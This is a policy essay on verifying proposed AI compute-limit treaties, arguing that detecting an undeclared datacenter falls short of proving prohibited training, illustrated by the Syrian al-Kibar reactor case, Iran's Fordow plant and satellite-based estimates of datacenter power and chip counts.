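# Why discovering a datacenter does not prove prohibited AI training

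## What has to be proved when a datacenter is found

Several proposed treaties would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Each would need a verifier, a body or state that checks whether the parties comply, and an obvious worry for any verifier is a large unreported datacenter. Suppose such a treaty is in force, and a state that signed it has promised to report its large datacenters. Satellite images then show an unreported site in that state, with two long windowless halls, a new electrical substation, and rows of cooling units on the roofs. The state may well have broken its promise to report, but the images supply only a small part of the proof needed for the separate charge that someone trained a prohibited model there.

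The case is hypothetical, because no treaty limiting AI training is in force as of December 2026, though people have been drafting them for some years. An early draft was Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). A later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a halt led by the United States and China, and grants that the political will for it does not yet exist. Some company leaders want less than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for slower progress, with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments as the last of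 three steps. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Governments are further from agreeing to limit training. At the United Nations in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged "the responsible pacing of AI", and less than an hour later President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and on human control over military decisions that involve AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but neither agreement limits training. The think tank IFP has recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures,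 so that they exist if the politics change.

### Training, inference and the compute threshold

A datacenter is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network cables they need. Many datacenters store files, host websites and process payments. The ones that matter to an AI treaty contain AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 such operations a second. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at roughly half a million dollars in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, reports that developing a leading model takes thousands of high-end chips for several months, and that the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands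 of chips by early 2025.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, make those changes, and go on to the next batch. Later tuning also changes the parameters, so it counts as training too. Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips run a question through it to produce an answer, and the parameters stay the same. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do either, and an operator can switch from one to the other without altering the building.

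Scher and colleagues distinguish training from inference because they want people to keep the AI applications they already have while nobody builds more capable systems, and a limit on training roughly achieves that. But if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running, they say the rules must also cover inference, which would be more intrusive to check. The line between training and inference therefore matters to a charge of prohibited training only because the treaty's drafters chose to draw it there, and a treaty written a few years from now might draw it elsewhere.

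The other line is the compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a treaty rule applies. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds. They would ban training runs above the higher one, 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between the two, and leave runs below the lower one unregulated.

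A compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Nobody knows how large a training run must be before the resulting model becomes dangerous, as Scher and colleagues admit, and they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. Drafters use computation anyway because outsiders can hope to count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that computation on this scale needs a great deal of physical equipment, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. A verifier who proves that a run was too large has therefore proved a breach of the rule, but would need a different investigation to establish whether the resulting model could hurt anyone.

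### The parts of the charge

Prohibited training is training that breaks a treaty rule, usually because it exceeds the threshold. To show that it took place at the site in the satellite images, the verifier needs all of the following to be true:

1. The site holds AI chips.
2. A party to the treaty controls those chips.
3. The chips did training.
4. The training exceeded the compute threshold.
5. No permission or exemption covered it.

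The halls might contain no AI chips. Ordinary servers also fill long, windowless buildings and need cooling, and a finished hall can stand empty while its owner waits for hardware. Baker and colleagues distinguish a cluster, which is a body of computing equipment, from a datacenter, which is the facility that houses one or more clusters. Rules on training apply to what people do with clusters, which a satellite photograph of the datacenter does not show.

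The location also does not establish who controls the equipment. The company that owns the building may rent its machines to a customer abroad, and that customer may belong to a state that never signed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers could get around location-based checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Even if all the parties are in the same country, the verifier has to decide whether the cloud provider or its customer is at fault, and whether a company acted with its government's backing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a duty to report could help answer these questions. A host government or cloud provider should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an international body would. Suspicion then falls on the customer if the host reports the violation, and on the host if it does not. This presumption is sensible, but it assumes that hosts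 can see what their customers are doing.

Even after confirming that a party controls the chips in a datacenter, a verifier still has to find out what the chips did. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing inference from training, and would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describes a scheme that puts special verification hardware inside datacenters and runs the sensitive computations in a further datacenter that both sides have verified. According to the report, verifying rules on datacenter-based AI could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Both proposals rely on evidence from inside the datacenter, which suggests that overhead imagery alone may not show how the chips were used.

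The threshold adds another difficulty because it applies to the total computation used in a training run. A thousand chips running for a hundred days do the same amount of work as ten thousand running for ten. From outside, the verifier can at best estimate how many chips a site has and therefore how fast it could compute. The total also depends on how long the chips ran, how fully the operator used them, and how many separate jobs shared them. A very large site may have spent its first year on hundreds of small, lawful training runs. A modest site may have done one part of a banned run and left the rest to other sites. Baker and colleagues account for split runs by treating chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, but the verifier still has to find the other locations.

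Finally, the agreement may allow the run. Scher and colleagues would allow medium-sized training with approval and would exempt AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a different agreement, between the United States and China, under which even a run above the threshold is lawful if the developer declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. The same computation on the same chips can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what the developer filed beforehand. For an unreported site, the lack of permission is probably the easiest item on the list to prove, since the verifier can search its own records and find nothing. An exemption is harder to rule out because it depends on what the model is for.

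Because all this is hard to prove, some drafters add rules that are easier to check, such as a ban on keeping more than a small number of chips outside monitored sites. An unreported datacenter full of AI chips would break such a rule whatever it was used for. Finding one would show that the state had hidden chips, but would leave open whether it had done prohibited training.

### Existence, capability and use

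The five items fall under three questions, which are easy to confuse when a suspicious site is in the news: does the site exist, could it do prohibited training, and did it? Good images can nearly settle whether the site exists. They give some evidence of whether it could do prohibited training, but a verifier who wants to be sure must also know about the chips and how the operator has connected them. Images give almost no evidence of what the site was used for. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

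Their own verification scheme has four separate checks: that declared computing happened as described, that it obeys the rules, that known clusters are not doing undeclared work, and that no large clusters remain hidden. A satellite discovery helps with the last check by showing that the list of clusters was incomplete, or at least may have been. The verifier must still do the other checks, which need records, measurements or people. Daley likewise treats finding a datacenter as a first step, after which an agreement could compel the site to produce logs of how its computers were used.

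AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. That may be true at sites where inspectors already work, but an operator who has kept a datacenter off the list has not yet let any in.

For some purposes, capability matters most. A government that fears a rival's sudden advance wants to know how soon the rival could complete a banned run, and a site that could begin one next week leaves little time to respond. Scher and colleagues discuss this problem as breakout time, noting that a state that decided to abandon the agreement might move quickly as long as large stocks of chips exist. Capability is therefore a good reason to demand an inspection early, but not to announce a violation, since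 every state with enough chips has it, including those that keep the treaty.

The proof must also cover how the datacenter was used in the past. If the operator finished a banned run in March and then spent the summer serving customers on the same machines, even a perfect account of what the site is doing in August would miss the run.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of the strength of evidence. It is how many times more often the evidence would appear if there were a violation than if there were none. If a dog barks on nine nights out of ten when a stranger is in the garden, and on three out of ten when there is no stranger, the ratio is three and the barking is worth checking. If it barks on nine nights out of ten regardless, the ratio is one and the barking carries no information. Even with a ratio of three, barking proves little by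 itself, because strangers are so rare that on most nights when the dog barks, nobody is there.

The same calculation works for any claim, with "true" and "false" in place of "violation" and "no violation". The satellite images then have a different ratio for each of the three questions. For existence, the ratio is very large, because clear pictures of two large halls almost never turn up where there are no halls. For capability, it is smaller, because buildings without AI chips can look much the same. For use, suppose the verifier already accepts that the site exists and has enough chips. The ratio for the mere presence of the halls, substation and cooling units is then close to one, because they would be there whether the operator was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

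Secrecy can raise the probability that a datacenter is being used for prohibited training, because a state with a banned run to hide has an obvious motive for leaving the site off its list. But a state may also want to hide a lawful military computing centre, and a company may simply fail to file its forms. How strongly an undeclared site suggests prohibited training depends on how often parties leave sites off the list for these other reasons. No treaty is in force, so there is no record from which to estimate this.

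Negotiators have faced evidence of this kind before. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the doubtful sites. Moscow had offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than figures from seismologists. The two sides never resolved this disagreement, which was one of several, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. A datacenter raises the same difficulty, though a nuclear reactor may not. For example, when the United States and Israel studied the building that Syria had put up at al-Kibar, its design and setting left little room for a civilian explanation.

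## How the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was identified and how long proof took

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large, nearly finished building in a desert canyon near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials called the site al-Kibar. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, calls it Dair Alzour, after the province. Syria insisted it was an ordinary military building. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and closed the case in September 2026, nineteen years after the strike. The building was easy to identify compared with a datacenter, because very few other things look like a reactor on the inside.

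### What the pictures showed

U.S. intelligence officials suspected nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria before they found the reactor. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing on 24 April, unnamed intelligence officials describe contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians that went back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear. They searched satellite images only after they had signs, in 2005, of a joint project somewhere around Deir ez-Zor. They found a large unidentified building in the region and went back through the archive for older pictures of it.

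The only good archive images showed a building that was already complete on the outside, with none of the features analysts look for in a reactor, such as a massive electrical supply, heavy ventilation or a cooling system. A plain box in the desert is weak evidence of a reactor, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. Analysts outside government had even less to go on. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a post on a nuclear policy blog, used the nickname "Box on the Euphrates" for the building and described the news of photographs from inside it as "finally, some evidence".

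In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of those photographs, taken with a handheld camera at different stages of construction. They show a steel liner, the reinforced-concrete vessel around it, and a floor with a regular pattern of vertical tubes. The officials identified these as parts of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. In such a reactor, uranium rods sit in channels through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction can run on natural, unenriched uranium. Carbon dioxide flows through the channels and carries off the heat. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium in the reactor, and a chemical plant can later dissolve the rods and extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

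The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel full of tubes, which a warehouse, a barracks or a missile workshop would have no use for. If genuine, they ruled out all the non-nuclear explanations. The officials would not say who had taken them, but showed that they were of this building by matching windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. They also traced a ventilation duct from a room inside, out through a window, to the same duct seen from above. A sceptic could still ask whether somebody had altered the photographs.

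The IAEA was better protected against forgery because it did not rely on the photographs alone. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (May 2011) says only that the photographs are "not inconsistent" with the agency's own estimate of the vessel's size. In images of the wrecked building from two member states, the agency also made out a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. It then bought a radar image, which agreed with the others as far as its resolution allowed. From all this evidence, it estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and a thermal power of at least 25 megawatts.

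The building's shape supported the same conclusion. Before the builders added thin outer walls and a light false roof, its outline resembled that of North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, and the arrangement of the tubes matched too. The IAEA found the dimensions comparable once it allowed for the large part of the building that lay underground. According to the US officials, only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. The likeness therefore helped to identify the type of reactor and the likely supplier. It is weaker evidence that the building was a reactor at all. The IAEA notes that known reactors of this type vary in core size, the position of the fuel pond and how much of the reactor is underground, and that al-Kibar fell within that range. A building can match such a wide range by accident more easily than it can match a single design.

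### The water, the uranium and the missile story

Syria offered an alternative explanation that the IAEA could test. Syria told inspectors in June 2008 that the building had been missile-related and that the nearby pumps were part of a system supplying river water to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres to the east.

The pipes contradicted this. Before the strike, one line ran from the pump house on the Euphrates to the building and another carried water back to a point downstream, as one would expect for cooling a reactor. Syria connected the system to the treatment plant only after the strike, when it removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the plant. The pumps could move enough water to remove 25 megawatts of heat, which a missile workshop would not need. The American officials had also considered an oil-fired power station and an irrigation scheme.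 They rejected the power station because the site had no turbines or fuel storage, and the irrigation scheme because no irrigation pipes led away from the site. The IAEA also judged that the building's layout, materials, openings and hatches did not suit the handling or launching of missiles.

Syria next argued that the region had too little electricity for a nuclear plant. IAEA inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment at the site and saw all the river pumps running. The pumps alone drew a good part of the power that such a reactor would need. The agency concluded only that the supply was "possibly sufficient", but that was enough to answer the objection.

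The inspectors took samples from the ground during the same visit. The samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this improbable because of the particles' form and distribution. The graphite particles were too small to test for the purity a reactor needs, and the steel was of types suitable for nuclear work but also for many other uses.

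Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the use listed in the shipping papers was acid filtration. After the strike, the agency stopped the deliveries with part of the order outstanding. The IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear use. That seems about right, because the inconsistent explanations suggest that the buyer had something to hide but don't show what it was.

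The concealment is similarly inconclusive. The false roof, the canyon and an earth bank that blocked the view from below make it very unlikely that Syria just forgot to declare the building, but armies hide conventional sites too. According to the Associated Press (2008), President Bashar al-Assad asked a Qatari newspaper whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. His point is fair, although guns around an empty-looking building in the desert would have drawn the attention that the false roof was there to avoid.

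Syria's conduct after the strike is stronger evidence. Crews worked at night and under tarpaulins. They removed equipment, blew up the remains on 10 October 2007 and covered them with earth. The demolition stripped away the lighter structure and temporarily exposed the heavy concrete inside, which satellites photographed. The Americans called this "inconsistent with peaceful nuclear intentions", which goes a little far, since a government may bury any kind of secret. But a state falsely accused of building a reactor has a strong reason to let inspectors examine the rubble, and the IAEA repeatedly offered to arrange access that would protect military secrets. Syria allowed one visit to the site, in June 2008, and after that refused to discuss what the building had been.

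### Could it have been a civilian reactor?

All of this evidence supports the claim that the building was a reactor. The further claim, that the reactor had almost no civilian use, needs an argument that does not rest on the design. Britain's Calder Hall station, which opened in 1956, had gas-cooled graphite reactors that ran on natural uranium. It supplied electricity to the public grid for decades and also made plutonium for British bombs. At the 2008 briefing, one reporter described the Syrian reactor as a Calder Hall reactor, whose design had been "out there for a long while". The reactor at Yongbyon is also officially a power station, which an IAEA footnote names as the 5 MW(e) Experimental Nuclear Power Plant Number 1. Likeness to Yongbyon therefore cannot by itself show that the Syrian reactor was built for something other than power.

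American officials argued that the reactor was not built to generate electricity because the site lacked the necessary equipment. A nuclear power plant uses the reactor's heat to boil water and drive a turbine, then sends the current out through switching equipment and power lines. The officials saw no switching equipment and no power lines leaving the site. The IAEA found buried cables, but these brought in power for the pumps. The reactor's heat would have passed through exchangers into water drawn from the Euphrates and returned to the river, without being used to generate electricity.

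Once the pipeline and pump house were complete in early August 2007, the officials could see no further construction that the reactor needed before it started. That suggests no turbines were planned, although an operator could start a reactor first and add a turbine hall afterwards. The reactor's size is another reason to doubt that it was meant to generate electricity. A reactor like Yongbyon's would have produced about five megawatts, which is very little in return for a decade of secret dealings with North Korea.

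The other possible peaceful use was research, but the officials said the reactor was less suited to it than facilities Syria had already made public. They gave the reporters little detail, so the case against research depends more on their word than the case against electricity does. Together, the design, the missing equipment and the hidden setting left very little support for a civilian explanation.

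The argument works because every civilian power reactor needs a turbine and a way to transmit its electricity, and analysts could look for both at al-Kibar and find neither. Datacenters have no obvious equivalent. The closest may be the network connection customers use to reach the machines, but that is a thin cable the operator can bury.

### Sure of the reactor, unsure of the bomb

In April 2008, the officials were unusually careful to separate what they believed from how much evidence they had for it. They had told President George W. Bush four things, and they told the reporters how confident they had been in each at the time of the strike.

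| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for years | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising after the strike |
| The reactor was to make fuel for a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

The last row puzzled the reporters, since the officials also said they could think of no other reason to build the reactor. One official explained, "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence." They had reached the weapons claim by elimination, reasoning that Syria would hardly have accepted the cost and political risk for anything else. But they had found no work on a bomb and no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, and without reprocessing the plutonium would have stayed in the used fuel. When a reporter pressed the point, an official agreed that the project made no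 sense without such a plant. The officials also could not tell another reporter where Syria would have got its uranium.

They had also considered whether Syria was hosting the reactor for North Korea, and decided that it was probably for Syria, with North Korea involved for the money.

The public version was less precise. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes". The United States had found a reactor, almost ready to run, that could have supplied a bomb programme, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken the statement to mean that the country had found the programme itself.

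### Three years to a finding, fifteen more to close the case

Nobody had told the IAEA about the site before the strike, and in its report the agency regretted both this and the use of force before it could establish the facts. By the time its inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had buried the remains. They visited al-Kibar only that once, and Syria refused to let them see three other locations that member states said were connected with the site.

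In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. It added in a footnote that it has long accepted that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible, and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the information it has. It offered no assessment of the three linked locations.

On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). The agreement, under which the IAEA checks Syria's nuclear activities, required Syria to declare a new nuclear facility and hand over the design information, and Syria had done neither. This duty applied well before any fuel arrived. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said it covered "the planning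 and construction of any nuclear facility", as quoted in 2008 by VOA, the American state broadcaster. The board therefore did not have to decide what the plutonium was for, or whether Syria would ever have made any. It did record a lack of confidence that Syria's programme was wholly peaceful, but as a reason for concern separate from the breach. If the rule had prohibited only building reactors for weapons, the board would have had to establish that this reactor was for weapons, the one claim in which American intelligence had low confidence.

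Very little happened for the next thirteen years, until the IAEA took samples at the three linked locations in 2024, the last year of Assad's rule. Shetty (2025) reports in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* that samples from one location contained processed natural uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide, an early step towards reactor fuel. The agency's statement makes clear that these samples came from a linked location, not from al-Kibar itself as some later news accounts say, so they widened the case from one building to a supply chain.

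After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave the inspectors the cooperation they had been requesting since 2008. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about an undeclared site containing nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, says in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) that the inspectors who went there in August had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages. Behind the walls they found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026), which draws on the agency's confidential report of 1 September, says that about 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The report also says that the fuel was made in Syria, and that excavation at al-Kibar had uncovered cooling works consistent with a reactor.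 These findings largely explain where the reactor's fuel would have come from, which American officials could not explain in 2008.

Tonnes of finished fuel rods are much stronger evidence of a reactor than the outline of a roof. A missile workshop can have a large water supply, but a country does not make and hide fuel for a reactor that never existed. Press accounts differ on how certain the agency was that the site was a reactor. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the agency's report confirmed that the site was a reactor under construction. A week later, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) described the agency as confirming that this was "very likely". On 9 September 2026 the agency's board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

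The fuel does not settle what the reactor was for, since Calder Hall also ran on natural uranium metal. The new report fills part of the gap that had troubled the reporters in 2008. One of the three linked locations had stored construction materials and was also meant for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). If so, somebody intended to extract the plutonium, which further weakens the peaceful explanations. But a plan to separate plutonium falls short of a bomb design. According to Zappei and Colborne's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, also complained that the report left out the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's part in it.

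Informed people still disagree about the reactor's purpose. Grossi had said earlier that the agency judged some of Syria's activities to be "probably related to nuclear weapons", according to Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*. In September 2026 he called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons, and added that "intentions cannot be judged". *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) quotes Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, as saying there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria. Kelley suggested that the plutonium may have been for North Korea, an explanation American intelligence had considered and set aside in 2008. The evidence for a reactor was already strong in 2008 and is now overwhelming, but the public record on its purpose has improved much less.

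Most of the delay came from a lack of permission to inspect rather than from the science of detection. The agency already had its photographs, samples and pipe surveys by 2011. It later got full access because the Syrian government fell, which no verifier can plan for.

### Fordow and the problem of capacity

Al-Kibar is in one respect a poor guide to datacenters, because a reactor with no turbine has few uses and datacenters have many. Uranium enrichment is a closer match. Natural uranium is mostly of a kind that does not sustain a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant spins it as a gas in centrifuges to raise the share of the kind that does. An official at the 2008 briefing said that a power station needs uranium enriched to about 3.8 or 3.9 percent and a bomb needs 90 percent, and that to get from one to the other "you just keep spinning it". Finding centrifuges therefore shows that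 a state can enrich uranium, but not whether the uranium is for power stations or bombs.

Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and its existence became public in September 2009. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, a group that studies nuclear weapons, tried to infer the plant's purpose from its planned size. The federation's *The Revelation of Fordow+10* reports that, on its own, Fordow was not well suited to either a commercial or a military role. It was also too small to be a backup for Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, as some Iranian sources had suggested. Its planned size therefore fit none of the purposes the analysts considered.

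The analysts concluded that Fordow made sense only if Iran meant to increase its capacity, with better centrifuges or more of them, and they argued that it was probably one of several such plants. A week later Iran announced ten more. The additional plants made every explanation more plausible, though to different degrees. The economic case was still weak unless Iran was willing to pay a great deal for security of supply. Several hardened plants could serve as a reserve that made bombing Natanz pointless, but only if together they could quickly enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Secret production of bomb material became harder to imagine, because Iran had announced the sites and IAEA inspectors would eventually be watching them. A government that wanted bomb-grade uranium from those plants would probably have to expel the inspectors first and produce it openly.

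The same centrifuge hall thus supported different conclusions depending on what else existed and who was watching it. The same is true of a newly found datacenter, which may be one of several sites sharing a training run.

Enrichment helps inspectors by leaving a product they can weigh and sample. Murphy reports that, before the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, far beyond the 3.8 or 3.9 percent that a power station needs. The size of an enrichment hall could not have shown this as plainly. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites, and the agency says it has lost track of the material. A banned training run leaves a file of parameters, which the operator can copy to another building and then delete. Outsiders looking at an unreported datacenter have to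 start with the building's location and size, and the power and cooling it uses.

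## What location, size, power and cooling reveal

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a hall with thousands of them must release that heat outdoors. Cooling equipment is therefore the most useful outward sign of an AI datacenter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group compiles a public database of large AI datacenters. The group's analysts look for cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a datacenter from a warehouse or a factory.

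The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how these features look from above. The main hall is usually the largest building around, with a flat, pale roof. Cooling towers are blocks with a few large round fans on top, and air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans. Backup generators are long boxes without fans. A building of the same size as the main hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These patterns come mostly from American sites and don't hold everywhere. In a hot country, for example, the substation may be indoors. A substation beside a hall may serve somebody else.

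Analysts usually need a rough location before any of this helps. Epoch AI starts from news stories, company announcements and permits. After reading that Amazon had datacenters somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. American intelligence found al-Kibar in much the same way. The federation doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large datacenters without a rough location, because the buildings are so generic. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the owners were not trying to hide their datacenters.

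### From cooling fans to a count of chips

Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units at a site, the fans on each unit, and sometimes the width of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

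IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

The first formula can work very well. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implies. A cooling unit's true capacity could be double or half the model's figure, but Epoch AI finds that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

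That accuracy depends on recognising the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The federation's study of Colossus, a datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the AI company xAI, compares several estimates of its power. The study's images show three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW for the smallest and 150 MW for another. The third looked about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's later announcements put the total at 300 MW, which roughly confirmed this. Epoch AI's method, which uses the cooling equipment, gave between 200 and 500 MW. Outsiders can evidently estimate a large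 site's power fairly accurately, particularly when a utility has published some of the capacities.

Estimating computing capacity from power adds further error. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, estimates 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Google's site and 480 at Huawei's, so an analyst who guessed the wrong chip maker could misjudge capacity by nearly a factor of two. The Huawei figure also assumes, from a rate reported for the surrounding district, that chips fill 76 percent of the racks, which satellites cannot check.

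### Construction and activity

Satellite photographs are better at tracking construction than at showing what happens afterwards. The federation's other case is a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna exaggerated its progress by announcing that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations should have been, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna had promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

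Much less changes outside a datacenter once it is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI used parked cars and coloured blurs on the fans, a sign that they were turning, to infer that buildings had started up. Water vapour above some of the towers later suggested that one building was still running. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that chillers and substations warm up visibly when a site goes into operation. Its latest satellite, launched in March 2026, can resolve details about 3.5 metres across.

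A warm roof and running fans show that chips are working, and may show roughly how hard, but answering customers' questions heats a building just as training does. Fast electrical measurements might distinguish the two, although satellites can't take them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main verification methods, which rely on chips, sensors and people.

Aerial photographs proved a violation of sorts in Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. The photographs were decisive because the permit limited the number of turbines, which stand outdoors and can be counted from the air. Photographs can't show whether a company is breaking a limit on training, because training happens inside the chips.

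### Ten megawatts and below

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites detect datacenters fairly reliably above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much less reliably below that. This threshold is uncertain because it rests on a single classifier by Joshua Clymer, which detected every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four.

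The physical argument for the line is stronger than the evidence from the sample. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a bank of towers beside such a small building is unusual. With 1,000 chips, the operator can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. With 100, the installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

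All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

A verifier who detects a site above the threshold must still distinguish it from many lawful ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide with more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. They add 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, where computers run day and night to earn digital currency. Together the mines can draw 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also look like large, steady loads to an electricity company. A steady 10 MW load is therefore a reason to look at a site more closely,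 but it is weak evidence that the site does AI work at all.

### Reading the electricity meter

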